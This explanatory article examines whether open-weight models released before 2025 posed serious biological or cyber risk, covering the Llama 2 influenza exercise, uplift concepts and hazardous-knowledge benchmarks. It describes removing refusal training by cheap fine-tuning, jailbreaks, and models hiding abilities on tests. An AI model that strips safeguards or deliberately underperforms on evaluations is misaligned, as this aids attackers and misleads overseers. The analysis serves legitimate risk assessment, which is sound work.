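# Had open-weight AI models reached dangerous capability levels before 2025?

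## What counts as dangerous, and which models are in question

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published the weights. A language model's weights are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep their strongest models closed, meaning that they store the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China published the weights of increasingly capable language models. Some researchers warned that these releases would help people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Others replied that the models offered little that a search engine did not.

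### What publishing the weights changes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones: broader access, easier customisation, use on the user's own hardware, no way to withdraw the model after release, and weaker monitoring. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has little power to enforce it. Meta intended its first LLaMA model only for approved users, but the weights were circulating more widely by March 2023.

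Refusal training is the safeguard that remains when someone downloads a model's weights. A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, including text on dangerous subjects in its training data. Developers therefore train it further on harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place, so anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data.

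OpenAI researchers removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that the company released in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This produced a helpful-only model, meaning one without the training to refuse. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer. A version trained both to comply and to do better at biology scored higher than human experts. Some of that gain was new ability, but anyone who had tested only the public version would have placed the model at the bottom of the scale.

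Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe. But the developer of a closed model can still notice misuse, fix the weakness and cut off the user. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that the safeguard tests it requires for its more dangerous models may be "difficult or impossible" to pass once the weights are public, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends mainly on what the model can do and on obstacles in the outside world.

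Measuring a model's capabilities requires elicitation, the effort to draw out the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. One common method is scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since methods keep improving. With open weights, this remains a concern long after release, because an attacker in 2026 can apply the methods of 2026 to a model from 2023, although by then the attacker can also download a better one.

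### The models

The following releases matter most to the dispute. Sizes are total parameter counts for the largest version of each, a rough guide to how much hardware a user needs.

| Model | Developer | Release | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 70 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 47 billion |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | April 2024 | 141 billion |
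| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 72 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion |

DeepSeek released R1 about three weeks after the end of 2024. It is still relevant because the company built it by further training the base model behind V3, which was already public in December. R1 therefore gives some idea of what a skilled and well-funded team could have done with weights that were publicly available before 2025.

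### Uplift and marginal risk

The usual measure of help to an attacker is uplift: how much better people do at a task with the model than with the internet alone. As a difference between two probabilities,

uplift = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet alone).

Researchers also express it as a ratio, the first probability divided by the second. The two forms can leave very different impressions.

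In a hypothetical case, an attack requires a sound plan and then competent laboratory work. With the internet alone, 1 novice in 20 produces a sound plan; with a model, 1 in 2 does. Either way, only 1 in 5,000 of the people with a sound plan can carry out the laboratory work. The model therefore raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is a tenfold increase but a difference of only 9 in 100,000. The increase still matters because, if a successful attack would kill a million people, the expected deaths per attempt rise from 10 to 100. A study that looked only at planning would report a gain of 45 percentage points, but readers could not estimate the danger from that figure without also knowing the chance of success in the laboratory.

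The example assumes that the model doesn't help with the laboratory stage, but experts disagree about that. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by doing. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, but "not absolute".

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books already allow. Absolute risk is the total chance of harm, regardless of how much the latest release contributed. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk: identifying the threat and the likely attacker, establishing how much risk exists without open models, describing existing defences, gathering evidence of what open models add, estimating how easily new defences could counter the added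 risk, and stating the uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They took this to mean that the studies had not shown an increased risk, not that the studies were wrong. In their own preliminary analyses, the marginal risk was low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

A low marginal risk can mislead over a series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last one published, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the absolute risk climbs. Such comparisons do affect release decisions. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models already available, and their finding that it added little contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

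### How two developers word the threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which it must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what that person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

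Anthropic's corresponding threshold in May 2025, CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". The detailed definition in an appendix is looser because it covers help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. Anthropic compares full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for attackers who have money and up to a year but start without specialist expertise, and admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still covers attackers with basic technical backgrounds but only includes chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

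Both baselines are fixed in the past, so these thresholds measure something close to absolute risk. A model could cross either threshold without adding to the existing risk if an equally capable model were already free to download. Both companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases such a model without comparable protection.

OpenAI uses a different kind of threshold for cyber attacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in 2025 and committed only to continued assessment.

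These thresholds are high. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so a model that helps with petty fraud or clumsy malware falls well short. The thresholds never bound Meta, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, but they are useful for comparison because the developers that wrote them also applied them to closed models stronger than the open models of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks. OpenAI was judging its own products, but its statement makes it harder to believe that the weaker open models of 2023 and 2024 could pose such risks. OpenAI's framework may soon change. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, still applies it to a new model, but Constantin (2026) had reported a month earlier,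 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

### What would count as evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from knowledge tests, in which researchers mark a model's answers to questions. A high score shows that the model can produce certain information, but not that a person could use it or lacked it before. Low scores are more informative. Wallace and colleagues make this argument about hacking exercises, where poor performance strongly suggests that a model lacks skills an attack would need, but good performance does not establish that it is dangerous.

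Planning exercises carry more weight because they involve people. One group plans an attack using the internet, another uses the internet and a model, and experts grade the results. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested biology experts and students and found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). With so few teams, only a large effect would have been statistically significant, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller one.

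A larger recent study shows that the first two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little training in the relevant science; for biology, that meant at least one college-level course but no completed degree in the field. One group planned with public tools only, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second, so the researchers could separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, the model sometimes gave instructions that graders rated equal to an expert's,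 but the team confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain.

Hands-on trials go further than grading written plans because they test whether people can carry out a task. Participants do harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to those for the dangerous task, or attack computers in a test network, with and without the model's help. Only such trials can show whether a model makes up for missing tacit knowledge. They are slow and expensive, and a harmless substitute may be easier or harder than the real task.

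When real incidents occur, they are the strongest evidence that a model is dangerous. A documented attack in which a model supplied something the attacker could not have found elsewhere would show that the model was dangerous. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the discovery of software flaws, but they found several real cases of people using open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

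The absence of incidents is much harder to interpret. Advocates of open release sometimes point out that no catastrophe followed Llama 2 or its successors. If those early models gave attackers no real help, we would expect no catastrophe whether or not it is safe to publish a model that does help, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about the next release. If the models did help, the absence is some evidence that other obstacles are preventing attacks, such as how few people want to attempt one or how difficult the laboratory work is. That evidence would still be modest, because when very few people try, each one's chance of success can rise a lot without a single case occurring for years.

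## Llama 2 and the 1918 influenza exercise

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and within two days other developers had published versions of its smallest model that no longer refused harmful requests. That autumn, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how much the largest model would help someone plan a biological attack once its refusals were removed. *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes how 17 people spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. None got all the information they needed, although one came close.

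### Why the questions were openly malicious

The researchers told participants to play a terrorist who never hides the purpose of their questions. They chose this setup deliberately, although a real attacker would be unlikely to behave this way.

The researchers wanted to know what would happen if a developer trained a much more capable model to refuse every dangerous request and then published its weights. No such model existed in 2023. Llama 2 would answer some sensitive biology questions if the user asked them innocently, so its everyday behaviour was a poor stand-in for that model's. But it almost always refused when the user announced a plan to kill people. If participants asked only questions of that kind, Llama 2 would behave like a model with reliable safeguards, and the researchers could see how much changed when the refusals were removed. They would then extrapolate from what Llama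 2 could do to account for the greater knowledge of future models.

Each participant put the same questions to two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side, one that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and one that was helpful-only. Participants could build on either model's answers and search the web for papers that the models mentioned. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks around Boston. Participants' backgrounds ranged from no biology to graduate study in synthetic biology, though none of the graduate students specialised in viruses.

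The 1918 pandemic killed between 50 and 100 million people, but the researchers chose its virus partly because it is unlikely to cause another pandemic. Descendants of the strain still circulate, so most people have some immunity. After talking to virologists and other experts, the team estimated a 95% chance, approximately, that a released sample would fail to spread. They considered it reckless to study access to anything more dangerous.

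Asking openly malicious questions suited a study of future safeguards, but it exaggerates what an attacker in 2023 gained from removing Llama 2's refusals, because the attacker could have lied to the original model instead. One participant did this, using a cover story from the helpful-only version, and the original model began to answer. Only 11 of the 17 participants strictly followed the instruction to be open about their intentions.

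### The private checklist

To score the exercise, Gopal and colleagues used published sources to work out several ways someone might obtain the virus. They listed the key information each route required, then read the participants' chat logs to see who had found which items. They kept the list private and blanked out the labels in their diagram of the results so that the paper could not serve as a guide.

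That was a responsible decision, but it makes the result hard to check. Outsiders can't tell whether participants found the difficult items or ones that anyone would learn from an encyclopedia. The same team also wrote the list, ran the event and marked the logs. Researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for a larger set of logs, and the team considers each request individually.

The original model nearly always refused openly malicious requests, and after one refusal it often declined harmless-sounding questions too. The helpful-only version nearly always tried to answer, sometimes after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one of the participants found this version much more helpful than the original. Several believed afterwards that someone with suitable laboratory skills could obtain the virus.

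The helpful-only model tried to answer but often made things up. One participant reported that the papers, figures and database entries it cited were frequently fake, though still useful as a starting point for a search. Participants lost a lot of time to such errors. The participant who came closest to succeeding may have failed only because the model gave poor or misleading information at a crucial point.

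When participants had missed an item, the researchers questioned the helpful-only model themselves and found every time that it could supply the missing information when asked the right question. They also reported that it could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses".

That condition matters because the researchers had written the checklist, so they knew what to ask for and could spot a wrong answer, while a novice could do neither. Their follow-up questions tested the model's knowledge and show that it contained the information. The 30-minute figure applies to an expert, who could have used the published literature instead, as the researchers themselves had done.

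### No group without a model

The exercise could not measure uplift because it had no control group using only the internet. Every participant had both models and the web, so nobody knows how many checklist items they would have found in the same time with only a search engine.

The lack of a control group matters less for the strictest outcome, a complete set of information. No participant achieved it with the model's help, so the measured uplift could not have been positive, whatever a control group had done. But with only 17 participants, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A control group would have been most useful for judging partial progress. If people with only a search engine had found half as many items, Llama 2 would look like a real help to a beginner, but if they had found more, its fabrications would have made it a hindrance.

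Kapoor and colleagues scored the exercise against their six steps for estimating marginal risk. They found that Gopal and colleagues had identified the threat clearly and partly described existing defences, but had not done the other four steps. The exercise included no comparison with information on the internet, and no evidence on how well the safeguards of closed models would withstand jailbreaks or fine-tuning. An earlier classroom exercise by some of the same researchers also lacked an internet comparison, but later studies included one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those published by the end of 2024 and found none that reported a statistically significant uplift, although most tested closed models.

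In the harshest criticism, *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) argues that anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models because of biological weapons must show both that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If knowledge accounts for 0.1% of the difficulty and laboratory work for the rest, a perfect tutor can remove only that 0.1%. The exercise addressed neither point, because every item on the checklist came from published sources available without Llama 2 and no participant attempted any laboratory work.

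1a3orn goes further and doubts that research of this kind could ever have produced a reassuring answer. That is a little unfair to this exercise. If Llama 2 had provided no useful information about the virus, the checklist would have stayed largely empty, and the researchers would have had to report it. They did report that nobody finished. 1a3orn is also suspicious because Open Philanthropy funded much of the research and advocacy on this subject, including this exercise. The funding is a reason to read the work carefully, but the missing control group would be just as serious a flaw if someone else had funded it.

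One author later accepted that a control group using search engines would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study does not show that the open-weight models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed including such a group before the study and decided against it.

### Present models and future ones

Jeff Kaufman, a more sympathetic critic who worked at SecureBio with some of the authors, complains in *Public Weights?* (2023) that the paper alternates between two claims. The first is that publishing weights is dangerous because others can easily remove the safeguards. The second is that current models, without safeguards, already help people obtain the key information for causing a pandemic.

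Kaufman thinks the exercise demonstrates the first message well. But the researchers did not need 17 participants for that, because they could have asked the model the questions themselves. Recruiting people only makes sense as a test of the second message, and such a test needs a group without a language model. Even that would be imperfect, because an attacker with more than an afternoon could take a biology class, read textbooks or pay an expert to answer questions. Kaufman guessed that people without a model would do quite a bit worse, but bettors on a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%.

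Gopal and colleagues reply that their concern is mainly with future models. They argue that a model can act as a tutor by summarising papers, suggesting what to search for and helping a user judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They do not claim that it offers information nobody could find elsewhere. If such a tutor makes honest biologists more productive, as its developers hope, it will presumably help dishonest ones too. They expected later models to contain more knowledge and hallucinate less. They write that the models available in 2023 "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open access does more harm than good.

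So even the researchers who gave the warning did not think Llama 2 was too dangerous to publish. Many readers could easily have missed this. According to the paper's abstract, the modified model gave some participants "nearly all key information needed to obtain the virus", which sounds like a finding about a model anyone could already download. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the study under a headline about open-source language models making bioterrorism simpler.

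1a3orn's answer to the defence is that, if the claim concerns future models, the experiment is beside the point. The argument then rests on a forecast about what models will be able to do, and watching people struggle with Llama 2 for an afternoon adds little to it. 1a3orn also thinks that the tutor argument proves too much. In a world where web search arrived only in 2020, someone could have written the same paragraph about Google, which also saves people from hunting through journals, and few would have concluded that search engines should be illegal. (Gopal and colleagues did not propose a ban. They wanted developers who publish weights to carry insurance and to be liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage.)

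The analogy with search is a good reply to the claim that any added convenience is unacceptable, but it does not show how much convenience a model adds. Kaufman points out that the relevant knowledge is scattered and hard for most people to assemble, whereas an experienced virologist who was always willing to answer questions could guide them through it. The disagreement is therefore about how closely a given model matches that virologist, and how much such a person could help someone with no laboratory skill. Llama 2 fell far short of this, since its users had to check its answers against sources they were poorly equipped to judge.

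*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports Gopal and colleagues' forecast about later systems. It documents people with limited training in biology who performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with the help of newer models. It cannot make up for the missing comparison in the 2023 experiment, because the models are different.

### What it cost to remove the refusals

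The firmest result of the exercise is how little it cost to train Llama 2 to answer anything. The helpful-only version was based on Spicyboros, a variant that outside developers had fine-tuned for this purpose, and Gopal and colleagues put the cost of that fine-tuning at about $200. They estimated that training Llama-2-70B from scratch would cost someone who rented the computers between $3 million and $6 million, at least 15,000 times as much. Because the makers of Spicyboros shared their work online, an attacker might not have had to spend even the $200.

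Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) independently arrived at a similar figure in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spending less than $200 and using a single graphics processor. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, Meta's model refused 744 and their modified version refused 5. The modified version kept its general ability, scoring 63% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 62% for the original. They also found that the original refusals were fairly weak. On another set of requests, a simple jailbreak lowered the refusal rate of Meta's models to between 35% and 55% without fine-tuning.

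Refusals were easy to remove from at least one closed model as well. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make both Llama 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 respond to most harmful prompts. OpenAI let customers fine-tune ChatGPT-3.5 through its own service, so they could undo the safeguards without having the weights. This reduced the marginal risk of Llama 2's release in 2023, although OpenAI could still screen its customers' training data or withdraw the service.

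Gopal and colleagues also spent about $20 training the helpful-only model on published virology papers, expecting this to make it considerably more informative. Critics objected that this made the experiment more a test of the papers than of Llama 2. In a revised version dated 1 November 2023, the researchers added that the virology training had not noticeably helped. 1a3orn complained that the revision did not explain how they knew. One of the researchers said the team had compared the tuned model with the original Llama 2, which they had prompted past its refusals, and found that both revealed similar amounts of information, but this comparison was not yet in the paper.

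If that is right, the model's answers came from Meta's original training, which removes one objection. It also suggests that making a model willing to answer is much easier than making it more knowledgeable. 1a3orn concluded from this that a developer who kept virology out of the original training data could safely publish the weights, because nobody would be able to put the knowledge back. One $20 attempt is weak evidence for that. A better-funded team might succeed, and OpenAI later raised gpt-oss's biology scores through further training.

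The cost of removing a model's refusals doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Removing Llama 2's refusals cost $200, and it would have cost about the same if the model had known no biology. The modified model no longer refused requests, but it invented sources and misled the people who relied on it, and nobody measured whether it was more useful than a search engine.

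## What early open models scored on tests of hazardous knowledge

By the end of 2023, anyone could download a model that correctly answered 76% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 82%. SecureBio estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that developing a written test like this costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial with enough human volunteers to be reliable costs millions. Once a written test exists, researchers can run it on every new model. They disagree about how much the scores reveal about a model's usefulness to an attacker.

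### How the tests work

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge with 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Each question has four answers to choose from, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and consultants first worked out how a model might help at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

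The questions cover material close to the most dangerous knowledge, such as earlier research an attacker would have to understand first, because publishing the most dangerous knowledge itself could help attackers. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. The two open models they tried scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests the public test is a reasonable stand-in for a test of more dangerous knowledge.

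WMDP also avoids the problem of refusals. Li and colleagues counted the letter from A to D that a model assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of asking it to write one. A model that would refuse to discuss the subject in conversation can therefore still get full marks.

*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate science. It tests skills that biologists use in ordinary research, such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. The part most relevant to misuse is ProtocolQA, which is about protocols, the written instructions for laboratory procedures. The question writers put an error into a published protocol and describe an experiment that failed as a result, and the model has to choose the correct fix.

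BioLP-bench, also from 2024, uses protocols with mistakes too, but it is not multiple choice. The model has to find the mistake and explain how to correct it.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is meant to test tacit knowledge. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from SecureBio, describes how it was made. SecureBio recruited virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. About two-thirds include an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment.

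In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16. SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their specialities. They could use the internet but not a language model, and they scored 22.1% on average.

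### The scores

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Not found" does not mean that nobody has published a score.

| Model | Release | Weights | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | | not found | 79 | 38 | 22.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | October 2023 | open | 65.5 | not found | not found | not found |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | open | 76.3 | not found | not found | not found |
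| Llama 2 and 3, Mixtral, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3 | July 2023 to December 2024 | open | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 81.6 | not found | not found | not found |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | closed | not found | 53 | 17 | not found |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | closed | not found | 48 | 7.1 | not found |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | closed | not found | 81 | 36 | not found |
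| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | closed | not found | not found | not found | 33.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | closed | not found | not found | not found | 43.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | closed | not found | 79.0 | 37.0 | 61.0 |

Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of a small Mistral model, Yi comes from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Grok comes from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's scores appear on the *ProtocolQA*, *BioLP-Bench* and *Virology Capabilities Test* pages of LLM Stats, a website that collects test results. Different teams produced the figures using different prompts, so a gap of a few points within a column means little unless one team tested both models. The experts who took ProtocolQA were scientists with doctorates, while those who took BioLP-bench were graduate students.

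The table has no scores for most of the models at the centre of the dispute. In an independent study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) evaluated 27 models from all the major AI companies on eight biology tests, including parts of WMDP, LAB-Bench and the VCT. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their own biological-risk tests. Their review, written for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, found no sign that the open-model developers Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any, but Meta had carried out a trial of Llama 3 with human participants.

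Zephyr and Yi are still a useful guide. Zephyr has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest Llama, Mixtral, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so most of those probably scored higher on WMDP. Any estimate of how much higher would be a guess, and a guess about the laboratory tests would be less reliable because the table has no open-model results for them.

### What 76.3% and 81.6% show

The scores of Yi-34B and GPT-4 are the best pair to compare because Li and colleagues tested both models in the same way. Both scores include some lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With four options, its expected score is *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). Solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

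corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Corrected for guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions, Yi's score is (0.763 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 68%, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 54% for Zephyr. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, which is too simple. Rodriques warns that models can beat chance by ruling out unlikely options. A model that could eliminate two wrong options on every question, and guessed between the other two, would score about 50%, or 33% after the correction, without being able to identify any correct answer outright.

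GPT-4 answered about 80 more of the 1,520 biology questions correctly than Yi did, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so the gap is too large to be explained by the particular choice of questions. After the correction, Yi's score was still about nine-tenths of GPT-4's, so someone who wanted facts of this kind lost little by using the open model.

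WMDP doesn't test whether a model can explain things clearly, notice a user's mistakes or combine many facts into a workable sequence. Helping an attacker also involves these abilities, so Yi would not necessarily have given nine-tenths as much help as GPT-4. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to put its knowledge together. On a separate test of conversational ability, Yi scored 7.65 and GPT-4 scored 9.13, a wider gap than on WMDP.

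The two scores also don't measure uplift, because a test score shows what a model knows but not what an attacker could find without it. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers, which an attacker could also read. If GPT-4 helped only slightly, as OpenAI's own trial suggested, a model that gave nine-tenths as much help would also have helped only slightly.

The scores in the other two subjects were much lower. On the computer-security questions, Yi scored 45.8% and GPT-4 51.8%, or 28% and 36% after the correction. In chemistry, the corrected scores were 39% for Yi and 46% for GPT-4. People arguing about pandemics often quote only the biology figures, which overstate what these models knew about weapons and attacks in general.

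### The trouble with high scores

Another problem is that the models had probably been trained on many of the open-access papers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorised a fact may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands it. Ho and Berg thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. They were also unsure what ProtocolQA measures, because its errors are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct version of a public protocol.

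They considered the VCT much more informative than either, because it focuses on virology and asks about problems that are hard to look up. However, SecureBio says that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, because all the techniques are standard ones that researchers use every day. The right answer to each question is whatever several virologists agreed on, and a single virologist matched it only 22.1% of the time. OpenAI's o3 scored almost twice as high, which shows that it was better at predicting what a group of experts would agree on. That ability is useful in an adviser, but the score does not mean that o3 has twice a virologist's chance of getting an experiment to work.

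Tests also become less informative as models improve. Justen found that over three years the best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold and the best score on ProtocolQA more than doubled, but that WMDP's biology questions no longer measured improvement well. Once every strong model scores near the top of a test, the test cannot show which of them would be more useful to an attacker. An open model that matches a closed one on such a test may still be well behind it.

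FutureHouse and its partners responded with a harder version of LAB-Bench, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026). It replaced multiple choice with open answers and, for some protocol questions, gave the model a whole document in which to find the error. Some of the protocols had never been published. On the task types that both versions cover, accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model. Some of that drop comes from harder material, but some must come from removing the answer choices, which had inflated the old scores. Developers still use the older tests. In 2026, xAI reported results on WMDP, LAB-Bench and the VCT for Grok 4.6.

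Two tests that seem to measure the same skill can also give conflicting results. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o scored 53% and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%, which makes them look about equally good at troubleshooting. On BioLP-bench, GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude scored 7.1%. Nobody has fully explained why the two tests' results differ.

More broadly, Ho and Berg complain that the tests leave out the physical side of making a weapon, such as manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Peppin and colleagues made a similar objection in 2024. They wanted policymakers to work out precisely how a model might lead to physical harm, then run realistic, properly controlled experiments, before relying on assessments whose link to real risk nobody had established.

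### Why people use them anyway

Li and colleagues accept that equipment and materials may be the real bottleneck, but they give three reasons for testing knowledge anyway. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce the physical obstacles over time. Some knowledge helps an attacker get around those obstacles. And an attacker who learns about a more dangerous threat could do more damage even if the chance of success stays the same. The first reason is a forecast, and the other two depend on the model supplying something the attacker couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

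The VCT provides a better argument, because it covers the points at which virologists expect people to get stuck without experienced help. SecureBio partly agrees with the objection that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the point where those questions arise. This is plausible for someone patient, though less so with Llama 2, whose users lost so much time to invented sources.

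Written tests are also useful in practice because, as Ho and Berg point out, they are the only kind of evaluation that lets anyone compare models across companies and over time. The companies often describe their other biological-risk evaluations in so little detail that outsiders cannot tell what they measure. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the results made it hard to rule out the possibility.

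### What low scores can rule out

Critics and defenders of the tests mostly agree that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot find a planted mistake in a protocol, even when told there is one, is unlikely to help a beginner whose experiment has failed for unknown reasons. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the world in mid-2024, both scored less than half as much as graduate students on BioLP-bench. Open models of the same period were generally no stronger, so they would probably have done badly too. This is the table's best evidence, though indirect, that open models had little to offer in the laboratory.

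Results on the VCT suggest the opposite. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. If the median virologist is the right comparison, closed models had passed experts at troubleshooting before Meta released Llama 3. But even the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better than 75% of the virologists, got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, though the marking is strict and some of those answers would have been partly right. A novice who relied on Claude would still have had no good way to tell which answers to trust, whereas a virologist might notice a bad suggestion before wasting time on it.

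A low score is also only as reliable as the testers' efforts to draw out what the model can do. SecureBio warns that models sometimes recognise a test and hide their abilities, and that a company could deliberately train its model to do badly on tests of hazardous knowledge. It adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly suspecting a safe one.

Low scores also go out of date quickly, because a developer's next model may do much better. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May and o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, in September. On BioLP-bench, o1-preview scored 36%, twice as much as GPT-4o and almost level with the graduate students.

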